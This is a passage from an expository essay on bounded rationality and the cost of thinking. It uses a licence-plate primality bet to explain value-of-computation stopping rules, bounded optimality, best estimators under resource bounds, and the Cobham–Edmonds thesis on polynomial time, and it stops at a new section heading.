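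Once the pedestrian knows the number is odd, they would accept the bet, so a later check helps only if it finds a factor and saves the stake. Dividing by 3 does this a third of the time, so it is worth 1/3 of a stake. By the same argument, dividing by any later prime p is worth about 1/p of a stake.

| Next check | Share of numbers that get this far | Value of the check, in stakes |
|---|---|---|
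| Divide by 2 | 1 | 0.194 |
| Divide by 3 | 1/2 | 0.333 |
| Divide by 5 | 1/3 | 0.200 |
| Divide by 7 | 4/15 | 0.143 |
| Divide by 11 | 8/35 | 0.091 |

At a price of 0.1 stakes per check, the pedestrian should divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn, stopping after 7 or as soon as one divides the number evenly. Most numbers are divisible by 2 or 3, so this takes 2.1 checks on average. It costs 0.21 stakes and brings in 0.466, for a net gain of about 0.26.

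The number on this plate passes all four checks, and the pedestrian bets at a probability of 27.6% and loses. The first prime that divides the number is 271, and checking that far would be worthwhile only if each check cost less than 1/271 (about 0.0037) of a stake.

### Looking more than one step ahead

If the price rises to 0.22, a pedestrian using the one-step rule stops at once and declines the bet, because the parity check is worth 0.194 and no other check is worth more. It would be better to check parity and then divide by 3 if the number is odd. A third of all numbers are odd and not divisible by 3, and for those the bet is worth 1.083 stakes, or 0.361 on average across all numbers. The pedestrian always pays for the first check but needs the second only half the time, so the two cost 0.33 on average and the plan nets about 0.03. The one-step rule leaves out part of the value of checking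 parity, which is that an odd result makes dividing by 3 worthwhile.

In this bet the loss is small and arises only at prices between 0.194 and about 0.241. The same thing can happen if the pedestrian has no bet to consider and only wants a low Brier score. Before dividing by p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q). Dividing by p lowers it by q²/(p − 1) on average. Because q is squared, the first check is worth little when primes are rare. The parity check reduces the error by 0.0040. For numbers not ruled out by earlier checks, dividing by 3, 5 and 7 reduces it by 0.0080, 0.0090 and 0.0093. If each check costs the equivalent of 0.005 in squared error, the one-step rule again stops immediately, although a plan to do up to four checks has an expected net gain of about 0.003.

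To account for later steps, Hay and colleagues treat thinking as a sequential decision problem. The state of the problem is the list of results so far. At each state the reasoner either does another calculation, at a cost of c, or stops and takes the action that looks best. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and its worth is

E[M at the end − c × (number of calculations done)].

They prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another calculation, the best policy calculates too. The rule may stop too soon, but stopping is right if the rule would also stop in every state that further calculation could reach. This confirms the decision to stop after 7 at a price of 0.1, since every later division is worth 1/11 or less.

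Hay and colleagues also bound the average amount of thinking. Under the best policy, the expected number of calculations is at most the value of knowing the answer outright, divided by c. For the plate, an oracle would be worth 10 × 6.3%, or 0.631 stakes, so at a price of 0.1 the pedestrian should never plan on more than 6.3 checks on average. (The best policy uses 2.1.)

But the bound applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. The reasoner can simulate the second option any number of times, at a small cost each time. If successes and failures stay nearly equal, the next simulation is worth as much as the first was, whatever the earlier ones cost, so the best policy is to continue. This can go on for any length of time, so a reasoner who follows the best policy can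 end up with a total computing cost greater than the decision was worth.

The value of a calculation also depends on the other options, so the reasoner cannot score each calculation in isolation. In another example by Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option C has a known value. If C is worth 0, looking at A has a value of 0.25 by the one-step formula, and looking at B has no value because the reasoner would choose B whatever the result. If C is worth 1, looking at B has a value of 0.375 and looking at A still has a value of 0.25.

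Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy that falls between the one-step rule and the full problem. It looks any number of steps ahead but assumes that all of them will concern the same option. In simulated choices among 25 options, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule, which often reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) extends this work to searching a tree of possible moves. In such a search, a calculation changes the reasoner's estimates and also opens up new positions to examine, so its later uses matter even more. The paper also works out when the calculation that gives the most information is the one that most improves the decision. The two can differ for the pedestrian's first check, since dividing by 5 gives some information about whether the number is prime but would not change the decision.

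### Charging for whole programs

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) account for the computing resources used by a whole program instead of by each step. In their games, a player chooses a program that takes an input and produces the player's move. The payoff depends on the move and on the resources the program used for that input.

Halpern and Pass's opening example has only one player, who receives a random odd number of n bits. The player wins $2 for correctly saying whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is. Halpern and Pass expect most people to pass when the number is large, because a right answer earns only $1 more than passing.

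With these payoffs, guessing beats passing only if the chance of being right exceeds 1,001 in 1,002. About 2.9% of the odd numbers between 2^100 and 2^101 are prime, so someone who always said "composite" would lose about $27 per guess on average. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and beyond about 870 digits fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime. A player who says "composite" without testing the number then earns more than $1 on average, so passing is no longer the best choice. How much computation is worth doing therefore depends on how accurate a guess would be without it.

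In the formal version, with numbers between 2^100 and 2^101, programs that take less than 2 units of time are free, and slower ones cost $2. Printing a fixed answer takes 1 unit, and testing for primality always takes more than 2. A player who runs the test wins $2 but pays $2, so passing is better. Halpern and Pass then consider a longer free allowance, which may be long enough for a randomised test but not an exact one. Eight rounds of the Miller–Rabin test would be enough, because a number of this size that passes all eight has a more than 99.9% chance of being prime, and the player then does better by answering "prime" than by passing.

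The player has to choose the program before seeing the number, because for any single number one of the two fixed answers is right and needs no computation. In ordinary game theory, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each input the player might receive. Halpern and Pass show that this fails once running a program lowers the player's utility.

The standard result that every finite game has an equilibrium can also fail when computation reduces players' payoffs. In a two-player game, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. The only equilibrium in ordinary rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose at random. Suppose choosing at random reduces a player's payoff more than always playing the same move does. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and brings a smaller reduction, so neither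 player will randomise. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising doesn't reduce payoffs and each player chooses from a finite set of deterministic programs or randomises among them.

Halpern and Pass's 2011 paper uses the same framework to explain why people pay for facts that tell them nothing directly about the answer. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the player has time to try 2^20 combinations. Learning the first 20 digits leaves every possible secret as likely as before, so the usual formula gives those digits no value. Yet they raise the player's chance of opening the safe from less than one in a million to certainty. Halpern and Pass call the gain the value of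 computational information, and in this case it is almost the whole million dollars.

### Costs as an explanation of human error

Behaviour that looks irrational may make sense once the effort of thinking is counted. Halpern and Pass consider someone guessing a hidden yes-or-no fact from a series of signals, each of which is more likely right than wrong but takes effort to read. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, a correct guess adds 1 to the reader's utility, and reading a signal subtracts 0.03. A reader who must decide in advance how many signals to read does best with three, which make the guess right 78.4% of the time. Reading five would raise this to 83.7%, but that adds only 0.053 to expected utility, while reading the two extra signals subtracts 0.06. The reader therefore ignores every signal after the third, which looks to an observer like giving too much weight to first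 impressions.

The effort of reading evidence can similarly lead two people to disagree. If they start with slightly different opinions and each stops reading once they are confident enough, early evidence may be enough for one of them to stop. That person misses the stronger evidence that comes later, while the other reads on and reaches the opposite conclusion.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this kind of explanation into a general method for psychology in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). The psychologist first specifies the problem a person's mind has to solve, then the procedures available to it and the time and mental effort each one takes. The psychologist works out which procedure best balances accuracy against time and effort, compares the resulting predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

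Such explanations can be too easy, because, as Halpern and Pass concede, someone can invent costs that make any strategy a program can carry out the best one. The costs therefore need independent evidence, and the most convincing way to get it is to change them and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Lieder and colleagues did this with anchoring, in which people adjust an estimate from a starting number but stop too close to it. If each adjustment takes time and reduces the error by less than the one before, stopping early is reasonable, and people should stop earlier when time costs more. In their experiments, the bias grew when time cost more and shrank when errors cost more.

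Halpern and Pass suggest a test of the same kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. In standard theory, players who know how many rounds there are should never cooperate, but people often do. If the effort of keeping track of the round number lowers a player's payoff, two players can both do best by copying each other's last move, because the gain from cheating in the final round is too small to justify counting. Showing the players a round counter would remove that effort. If they then cheated more at the end, that would support the explanation.

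### The cost of deciding how long to think

The pedestrian can see at a glance whether the number is odd. Finding that this check is worth 0.194 stakes required the prime number theorem, a logarithm and several steps of arithmetic, which is much more work than looking at one digit. If the pedestrian should weigh the effort of every calculation, they should also weigh the effort of that one, then the effort of weighing it, and so on without end. This regress is one way to spell out Savage's suspicion that a theory accounting for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox.

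Hay and colleagues show that when the choice is between a known payoff and an option with an unknown success rate, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the price of each one. At a price of 0.001, that is at most 247. But their method for finding the best policy takes time that grows with 1/c². If the price falls to a tenth, the limit on simulations rises about tenfold and the planning time about a hundredfold, so perfect planning takes more time relative to the simulations themselves.

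Halpern and Pass avoid the regress by assuming that players know how each program behaves and that choosing among programs does not reduce their payoff. They consider this appropriate for people with enough experience of the game. They acknowledge that in general, estimating a program's running time or its chance of being right is itself a computation. They suggest that a player could start with a few well-understood programs, including one that thinks about finding more and reduces the player's payoff when run, but the player would still have to decide when to run it.

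Because of the regress, nobody can justify every step of their thinking by first calculating its net value, but the net value is still meaningful. For a given problem and price, some policies are better than others even if nobody has worked out which, and a reasoner can follow a good policy without deriving it. For the licence plate bet, the best policy at any price below about 0.24 is "divide by each prime smaller than 1/c, then stop", which takes almost no thought to apply.

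Hay and colleagues tested a fixed stopping rule in Go on a small board. Their program stopped simulating games when an easily computed estimate of the value of another simulation fell below a set threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. They could not calculate the value of a saved simulation, so they found a suitable threshold by trial. In calibration runs of 1,000 games each, with 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games against a standard method. The program also used a different method to choose which moves to simulate, so the result can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone.

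A reasoner can also learn the value of computation from practice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) starts from the fact that this value lies between the one-step value and the value of knowing the answer outright. For the parity check, those bounds are 0.194 and 0.631 stakes. The method learns how to combine such quantities into an estimate, so the reasoner doesn't have to plan every sequence of calculations. The training may take a lot of computation, which the reasoner can spread over all the decisions that follow, but the method offers little help with a single unfamiliar decision.

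The remaining reply is to have a designer choose the program, working out a stopping rule once and building it in so that the program never has to calculate how long to reason. The designer's time is limited too, and the search for improvements must stop somewhere, perhaps arbitrarily, but its result can be used in millions of runs. In this approach, called bounded optimality, the goal is to find the best program for a given machine, and that program does not have to justify each of its steps.

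## Fixing a bound and finding the best estimate within it

In bounded optimality, the designer picks the best program that the machine and the deadline allow. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) describes the same method for probabilities. The first step is to fix a resource bound. A function is feasible if some program can compute it within that bound. The second step is to choose the most accurate feasible function, ignoring differences in the resources that feasible functions need.

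MacFie warns against leaving out the bound. No program can compute Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives some weight to every computer program. It therefore cannot be the right compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation, even though it is a tempting model of how mathematicians guess.

The choice of error measure also matters. If we judge functions by their worst question, always answering 1/2 is hard to beat, with a squared error of 1/4 on every question. A function with an error below 1/4 on every question would always be on the right side of 1/2, so rounding its answers would solve the problem exactly. When no feasible function can do that, always answering 1/2 is optimal and the method yields nothing useful. MacFie therefore prefers average error over a fixed distribution of questions, as Kosoy and Appel do.

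Comparing the feasible functions also takes computation. MacFie assumes that whoever compares them can carry out any analysis required. MacFie admits this is false, but the assumption stops the regress. It also means that a function can be the rational choice before anyone has found it.

### The best function of a summary

The best feasible function is easy to find in the finite model of Kosoy and Appel, where the reasoner sees only a summary m(x) of the question x. They call an estimator Q efficient if it depends on x only through the summary, so that Q(x) = q(m(x)) for some function q. If f(x) is the correct answer, the best efficient estimator is the average answer for each summary, or conditional expectation:

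P(x) = E[f(x′) | m(x′) = m(x)].

To see why, take the numbers from 1 to 30 again. Let f(x) be 1 if x is prime and 0 if not, and let m(x) be the remainder when x is divided by 6. The table shows the errors f − P in each class.

| Remainder | P | Errors f − P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/5 | 0.4 for 7, 13 and 19; −0.6 for 1 and 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.8 for 2; −0.2 for 8, 14, 20 and 26 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.8 for 3; −0.2 for 9, 15, 21 and 27 | 0 |
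| 0, 4 or 5 | 0, 0 or 1 | 0 for every number | 0 |

The errors sum to zero in every class because P is the class average. Now let Q be any other efficient estimator. Since f − Q = (f − P) + (P − Q), squaring and averaging gives

E[(f − Q)²] = E[(f − P)²] + 2E[(f − P)(P − Q)] + E[(P − Q)²].

P and Q are both constant within each class, so P − Q is too. In each class, the middle term multiplies that constant by errors that sum to zero, so it vanishes. The error of Q is therefore the error of P plus the average squared difference between them, so Q's error can't be lower than P's. For example, answering 1/3 for every number gives an error of 0.222, which is P's error of 0.093 plus an average squared difference of 0.129.

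Geometrically, f is a point in a space with thirty dimensions, one for each number, where the squared distance between two functions is their mean squared difference. The efficient functions form a subspace, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a constant gives another efficient function. This subspace has six dimensions, one for each remainder. P is the point in this subspace nearest to f, called the orthogonal projection of f onto it, and the equation above is Pythagoras' theorem for the triangle with vertices f, P and Q.

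A more detailed summary gives a larger subspace, so the error of the best estimate falls or stays the same. The old estimate is also the average of the new ones. For example, odd numbers leave remainders of 1, 3 or 5 when divided by 6, and their probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1 average 3/5, which is the best estimate for someone who knows only that the number is odd. MacFie suggests generalizing this idea by letting p(· | S) stand for the probabilities a reasoner should have given computing resources S. Extra resources then play the role of new evidence in Bayes' rule. In the finite model the analogy is exact, because a more detailed summary is new evidence about x.

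The estimators allowed by a limit on computation do not always form a subspace. Suppose an estimator may divide once, by 2, 3 or 5. The sum of an estimator that divides by 2 and one that divides by 3 needs two divisions, which exceeds the limit. The best estimator with one division gives odd numbers a 3/5 probability of being prime and even numbers 1/15. These probabilities average 1/3 over the ten multiples of 3, but only one of the ten, 3 itself, is prime. A critic can detect this error with one division, by 3, but the estimator needs a second division to correct it. The best estimate within an exact limit can therefore have a systematic error that is detectable within the same limit.

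This gives theorists a reason to prefer bounds that are closed under addition. The sum of two polynomials is a polynomial, so running two polynomial-time estimators and adding their results still takes polynomial time. Kosoy and Appel also require that the sum of any two permitted amounts of random bits, or of advice, be permitted.

### Budgets and prices

A reasoner can set a limit B on computation and choose the estimator with the smallest error within that limit. Alternatively, it can give computation a positive weight λ and minimise error + λ × computation. An estimator that is best for some λ is also best when B equals the computation it uses, because any estimator with a smaller error and no more computation would also have a smaller weighted sum.

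The converse holds if the curve of error against computation is convex, meaning that each extra unit of computation reduces the error by no more than the one before. The reasoner will then stop at a given point on the curve if the penalty per unit of computation is between the error reduction from the last unit before that point and the reduction from the next unit.

But suppose the curve has these three points:

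| Cost | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 |

With a budget of 1, the middle point is the best available, but no penalty per unit would lead the reasoner to choose it. The penalty would have to be at most 0.022 for the first unit to be worthwhile and at least 0.20 for the second not to be. The reasoner uses two units if the penalty is below 0.111 and none if it is higher.

The curve for the numbers 1 to 30, with the divisors chosen in advance, behaves the same way. Its errors are 0.222, 0.151, 0.093 and 0 for zero to three divisions. Doing three divisions is best when the penalty per division is below 0.074, and doing none is best when it is above. A reasoner guided by such a penalty would never do just one or two divisions, although each is the best choice when it is the most allowed.

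So far the bound has applied to each question separately. If the reasoner has many questions and only the average computation per question has to stay at or below 1 unit, it can do better than the middle point by tossing a coin for each question and using two units on heads and none on tails. The average computation is then 1 unit, and the average error is half of 0.222, or 0.111, instead of 0.20. Varying the probability of heads makes every point on the straight line between the two ends available, so the curve becomes convex. With a penalty of 0.111 per unit of computation, the reasoner is indifferent between the two ends and therefore willing to randomise.

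A budget shared among many questions therefore implies a price, which is the reduction in error that a unit of computation could achieve on some other question. This also answers the objection that prices for thinking are arbitrary, at least for a reasoner with a fixed total budget. But when each question has its own strict limit, choosing by budget and choosing by price can lead to different estimators. For example, a pedestrian who must answer before the car turns the corner cannot save seconds on this plate for the next one.

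### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian apply the budget method to agents that both make estimates and act. They start with a machine M, the set of programs it can run, and a probability distribution over the environments the agent might meet. Each program l has an expected utility V(l, M) over those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program with the highest V.

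Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible if some program for the machine M produces its outputs at the right time, which makes the feasible functions a much smaller set than the computable ones. A desktop computer can run a program that searches every line of a chess game to the end and then makes the best move, but it would run out of time long before moving. The function "play the best move within the time limit" is probably not feasible for that machine. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of these must have the best expected score under tournament rules, so a bounded-optimal program exists, though they do not identify it.

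Russell and Subramanian can find the best program for simpler machines. Suppose a machine has several decision procedures, each with a known running time t and a known quality q, which is the expected reward from following its advice. If there is a fixed deadline, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q among those that finish in time. If each second of running time reduces the reward by a constant c, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q − ct. The deadline corresponds to the budget discussed earlier, and c to the price. In Russell and Subramanian's example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline of six seconds, the second is best. All three have exactly 0.1 of quality per second of running time, so the slowest is best if c is below 0.1, and doing nothing is best if c is above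 0.1 (assuming doing nothing is worth zero).

When the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run several procedures in order of quality and keep the best answer so far. Russell and Subramanian tested this on a simulated mail sorter that has to read the zip code on each letter before the next one arrives. They gave it forty neural networks with different running times and assumed that slower networks read more accurately. At the best sorting speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same machine.

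### Why theorists use growth rates instead of exact budgets

The best program for an exact budget may stop being the best on a different machine. A limit of a million steps allows more computation if multiplying two numbers counts as one step than if each digit counts separately. Complexity theorists therefore usually ask how running time grows with the size of the question. As Russell and Subramanian put it, "absolute efficiency is the aim, asymptotic efficiency is the game". Cutting the time to sort a list from about n² steps to n log n is a real advance in this sense, but doubling numbers by shifting their digits instead of multiplying is not.

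An exact budget can also make the best estimator uninteresting. The one-megabyte table of seven-digit primes fits in an 8-megabyte computer, so the best program for that machine could look up the licence plate, which wouldn't show us how to estimate the answer without knowing it. If the questions can be of any size, a program of fixed length can store the answers to only finitely many of them, and, as MacFie notes, no finite set of inputs can affect an asymptotic comparison.

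MacFie adds that a theory that measures running time asymptotically also needs to measure accuracy asymptotically. Otherwise, a program could always improve its score slightly by storing answers to more small questions, without affecting how its running time grows, so there would be no best program.

Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a single constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times faster does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. The comparison uses each program's worst result among environments of the same complexity. For problems where the only question is how long the correct answer takes, this is equivalent to the usual definition of an asymptotically optimal algorithm.

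The allowance for a faster machine also makes it possible to do well without knowing the deadline. A combined program can run the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. If a rival program gives an answer after t seconds, the first deadline in the list that is at least t is less than 2t. The programs up to and including that deadline take less than twice the deadline in total, and so less than 4t. On a machine four times faster, the combined program therefore has an answer at least as good by time t. In the example with three procedures, the combined program reaches a quality of 0.7 after 2.75 seconds on the faster machine, while the best program for a deadline somewhere between 0 and 10 seconds reaches only 0.5, after 7 seconds on the original machine.

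This program still needs a stopping rule. If a signal marks the deadline, the program can stop then. If utility falls at a constant rate as time passes, Russell and Subramanian have to give the program a target quality that depends on that rate, so the rate must be specified even with an asymptotic bound.

How much a factor of four matters depends on the problem. With an algorithm that takes n² steps, a machine four times faster can handle questions twice as long in the same time. With one that takes 2^n steps, it can handle questions only two digits longer. The choice of machine can matter even when we compare only growth rates. The mathematician Blass observes that what counts as linear time, unlike polynomial time, depends on whether the machine can only add 1 or can add or multiply in a single step.

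The main disadvantage of an asymptotic standard is that it guarantees nothing about questions of any particular size. An estimator that answers 1/2 to every question shorter than a million digits and estimates very well on longer ones is as good by this standard as one that estimates very well at every length, even though the first would be useless to the pedestrian.

### No predictor dominates its whole class

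If a set of estimators is defined by how fast their running time grows, there may be no best one in the set. One such theorem is about predictors, which guess the bits of a sequence one after another and may toss coins to do so. Let P(L, n) be the probability that predictor L gets all of the first n bits right. L dominates another predictor s if P(s, n) is never more than some constant times P(L, n). A predictor runs in O(f(n)) time if it takes at most a constant multiple of f(n) steps on the nth bit, for large n. In general, no predictor that runs in O(f(n)) time dominates all the others that do.

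The proof takes f(n) = 2^n and uses a sequence whose bits vary in difficulty. Let the level of n be the number of times 2 divides it, so that odd numbers have level 0 and 12 has level 2. Suppose that if n has level j, computing the nth bit takes (j + 1) × 2^n steps, and the bit looks like a fair coin toss to any program with less time.

1. Let L be any predictor in the class. For some whole number c, it takes at most c × 2^n steps, so it has to guess every bit at level c or above.
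2. Let s be a rival that takes (c + 1) × 2^n steps. It computes every bit up to and including level c, and tosses a coin for the rest. It also runs in O(2^n) time.
3. At each n of level c, s is certain to be right and L has a probability of 1/2. The ratio of P(s, n) to P(L, n) therefore at least doubles at every such n.
4. One number in every 2^(c+1) has level c, so there are infinitely many of them, and the ratio grows without limit.

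If c = 3, for example, the rival gains at 8, 24, 40 and every sixteenth number after that. By the 1,600th bit, the rival is at least 2^100 times more likely to have made no mistakes.

The proof assumes that bits of exactly this difficulty exist, which is similar to the assumptions behind cryptography. A simpler argument avoids this assumption if we can choose the sequence after seeing the predictor. Suppose L computes a probability for each bit. Set each bit to the value L assigns the lower probability, or to 0 if the two are equal. L then assigns a probability of at most 1/2^n to the first n bits. Another predictor can run L and apply the same rule, which gets every bit right in almost the same time. The argument also works for polynomial time, so allowing the time limit to grow faster does not help.

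MacFie describes a related problem in a market where a polynomial-time program sets the prices of bets on whether sets of clauses are satisfiable. Unless P = NP, a trader also limited to polynomial time can make more than some fixed profit at infinitely many problem sizes. An estimator can do well on average over a fixed distribution of questions and still lose to someone with similar resources who chooses which questions to bet on.

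A predictor can dominate a class if it has a little more time than the class's members. For example, the rivals might take at most a constant multiple of n² steps, while the predictor L takes n² log₂ n. L starts by choosing one program at random from a list of all programs, picking the kth with probability 1/2^k, and then copies its guesses. If the program runs out of time on some bit, L guesses that bit by tossing a coin. Any given rival s runs out of time on only finitely many bits, so P(s, n) is at most a constant times P(L, n).

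The constant can be enormous. Ignoring the overhead of copying, a rival that needs 50n² steps runs out of time on every bit up to about the 2^50th, or roughly the quadrillionth. Tossing coins for those bits could cut L's chance of success by a factor of 2 for each bit. The guarantee is true but uninformative for any sequence of practical length.

The choice of bound therefore affects what "best" can mean. An exact limit on running time and program length leaves only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best, but which one depends on the machine. A bound on growth rate avoids most of that dependence, but a reasoner can then dominate its rivals only if it has more time than they do. Otherwise, "best" has to be defined by a weaker standard than domination.

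Average squared error is a weaker standard because small advantages do not multiply together. In the sequence with levels, a predictor that computes every bit below level c and answers 1/2 for the others has an average squared error of 1/2^(c+2) over a long run of bits. For c = 3 this is about 0.031, and computing one more level halves it. For any fixed c, some other predictor still does better by a fixed amount, but the possible improvement approaches zero as c increases. Kosoy and Appel allow for this by using separate parameters for the size of the question and the computing resources available, and they judge an estimator by how its error changes as these parameters increase.

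## Polynomial time as the bound: the Cobham–Edmonds thesis

Kosoy and Appel limit their estimators to polynomial time. The usual defence of that choice is the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, the claim that the problems which can feasibly be solved are those solvable in polynomial time. Complexity theorists call the class of such problems P when the questions have yes-or-no answers.

A theory of bounded belief needs both halves of the thesis. If every feasible method runs in polynomial time, a reasoner has an excuse for being uncertain about questions that no polynomial-time method can settle. The theory also needs the converse, that every polynomial-time method is feasible, to rule out this excuse when a polynomial-time method exists.

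### What Cobham and Edmonds claimed

Alan Cobham's *The Intrinsic Computational Difficulty of Functions* (1965), first given as a talk in Jerusalem in 1964, opens with the question of whether multiplying is harder than adding. Stephen Cook (1983) stresses the word "intrinsic" in the title, because Cobham wanted a theory of difficulty that did not depend on any particular machine. Cobham observed that the basic operations of arithmetic take polynomial time, and that the class of polynomial-time functions stays the same under many changes to the design of a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. In *A Survey of Classes of Primitive Recursive Functions*, his notes for a Berkeley course, Cook (1967) conjectured that this class is strictly smaller than the class computable in nondeterministic polynomial time, an early conjecture related to the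 one that P and NP differ.

Jack Edmonds's *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965) addresses the problem of making as many pairs as possible when only some pairings are allowed, as when a hostel assigns shared rooms to people who will share only with certain others. Twenty people can be paired off in 654,729,075 ways, and forty people in about 3 × 10^23, so trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical. Edmonds found a method whose number of steps grows no faster than n⁴ for n people, so doubling the number of people multiplies the bound by only 16. To explain why this was a mathematical result and not just a faster program, he added a digression that called an algorithm "good" if its difficulty grows "only algebraically" with the size of the problem. He wrote that, in practice, the difference between algebraic and exponential growth is "often more crucial than the difference between finite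 and non-finite".

Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) stress in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* that neither Cobham nor Edmonds said feasibility has to mean polynomial time. Both left open whether to measure time, memory or some combination. Edmonds warned that a rigid criterion could discourage work on useful algorithms that fail to meet it, and remarked that the problems anyone will actually consider are limited in size.

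Each also named a problem that seemed infeasible. Cobham's was testing whether a number is prime, for which a polynomial-time method has been known since 2002. Edmonds's was deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. László Babai's algorithm for that problem, published in 2016, takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential like 2^n.

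### Changing the machine and calling a subroutine

The best-known argument for the thesis is that reasonable machines can simulate one another with polynomial overhead. If a random-access machine, which resembles an ordinary computer, takes T steps, a Turing machine with several tapes can do the same work in about T³ steps, and one with a single tape can do it in about the square of that, T⁶. An estimator that takes n² steps on the random-access machine therefore takes at most about n⁶ on several tapes and n¹² on one. All three running times are polynomial, although their exponents differ greatly.

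Under a bound tighter than polynomial time, what a reasoner ought to know would depend on its hardware. For example, a Turing machine with two tapes can check whether a word is a palindrome in time proportional to the word's length, but a machine with one tape needs time proportional to the length squared. A linear-time bound would therefore require certainty about palindromes from a two-tape reasoner but not from a one-tape reasoner.

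The argument's weak point is the word "reasonable". Theorists exclude machines that can add numbers of any length in a single step, because real computers take longer to add longer numbers. But there is no agreed test for the hard cases. Ladha and colleagues observe that in practice a model counts as reasonable once someone has proved that a Turing machine can simulate it with polynomial overhead. The argument then assumes that polynomial overhead is acceptable, which is a large part of what it was meant to establish.

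Another reason for choosing polynomials is closure. If two procedures are feasible, it ought to be feasible to run one after the other, or to let one call the other as it works. Running them in sequence adds their running times, calling one at every step of the other multiplies them, and feeding a long output from one into the other substitutes one running time into the other. The sum, product and composition of two polynomials are all polynomials.

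Factoring shows what a reasoner loses without this property. Suppose a reasoner could decide in n² steps whether an n-digit number has a factor between 2 and any chosen k, though no such method is known. By halving the remaining range with each question, it could find the smallest factor of 7,614,829 in 12 questions. An n-digit number takes about 1.7n questions, so the search takes roughly n³ steps. Under a quadratic bound, the reasoner could be certain of the answer to each question but not have time to find the factor. If the bound is polynomial time instead, any reasoner that can answer the questions can also find the factor.

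| Operation | Linear bound | Quadratic bound | Polynomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run two permitted procedures in sequence | still linear | still quadratic | still polynomial |
| Call one permitted procedure at each step of another | up to n² | up to n⁴ | still polynomial |
| Move from a random-access machine to a Turing machine with several tapes | up to n³ | up to n⁶ | still polynomial |

The first row is enough for adding two estimators, which the geometric account of best estimates requires. The second row matters when someone checks an estimator by running it on many related questions and then corrects it using the results. Under a quadratic bound, this check may be too slow to include in the estimator.

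Quasi-polynomial time also has these properties, however. It is closed under all three operations, and a procedure that runs in quasi-polynomial time on one reasonable machine does so on any other. But polynomial time is the smallest class that contains the quadratic-time functions and is closed under these operations, as Ladha and colleagues point out. Someone who grants that quadratic time is feasible, and that feasible procedures can always call one another, must accept every polynomial running time as feasible, but could consistently accept longer ones too.

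Ladha and colleagues find the same gap when they try to adapt the classic arguments about computability. Alan Turing imagined a person calculating with pen and paper, and argued that a Turing machine could do whatever that person did. If the person has only a feasible amount of time and paper, the argument leads to a Turing machine with a time limit, but it does not determine the limit. A version for physical machines works only if f(n)² is feasible whenever f(n) is, and the only support for this assumption is that it seems plausible.

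Limiting time also limits memory. A Turing machine needs at least one step to reach each new cell of its tape, so a program that runs in polynomial time can use only a polynomial amount of memory. It can likewise read only a polynomial number of random bits.

### Building the feasible functions from simple ones

Cobham also described the polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines or running time. He started with a few simple functions and gave rules for building new ones from old. The most important rule lets a calculation work through the digits of a number one at a time, using the result so far at each step.

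Long division can find the remainder when 7,614,829 is divided by 271 by processing the digits from left to right. It starts with a remainder of 0. For each digit, it multiplies the current remainder by ten, adds the digit, and keeps only the remainder on division by 271. The successive remainders are 7, 76, 219, 26, 268, 243 and 0, so 271 divides the number exactly.

Cobham's rule restricts both the number of rounds and the length of the result. A calculation may run for one round per digit of its input, so the licence plate gets seven rounds rather than the 7.6 million it would get with one round per unit of the number's value. The length of the result must also stay below a polynomial in the length of the input. Without this second restriction, a calculation could square its result in every round. Squaring roughly doubles the number of digits, so a hundred-digit input could produce a number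 with about 2^100 digits. The second restriction also rules out exponentiation and finding the Nth Fibonacci number by repeated addition, because their results are too long. The 7,614,829th Fibonacci number has about 1.6 million digits, while the input has only seven.

In the version Aaronson presents, the starting functions include one that turns an n-digit binary number into one with about n² digits. These digits are used only to count rounds, so that a calculation can run for n² rounds, or n⁴ if the function is applied twice. The functions built this way are exactly those a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time.

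Aaronson concedes that this lengthening function and the limit on size seem to build polynomial time into the definition. Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook removed both in 1992. They separated the inputs that may control how many rounds a calculation runs from those that serve only as data, and required every result of a repeated calculation to count as data. Squaring a number means working through its digits, so their rule forbids squaring the running result in every round. The remaining functions are again exactly the polynomial-time ones. Several independent definitions lead to this same class, which is good evidence that it is a natural one for mathematicians to study, but does not settle whether people or computers can compute everything in it in practice.

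### What a reasoner can be said to know

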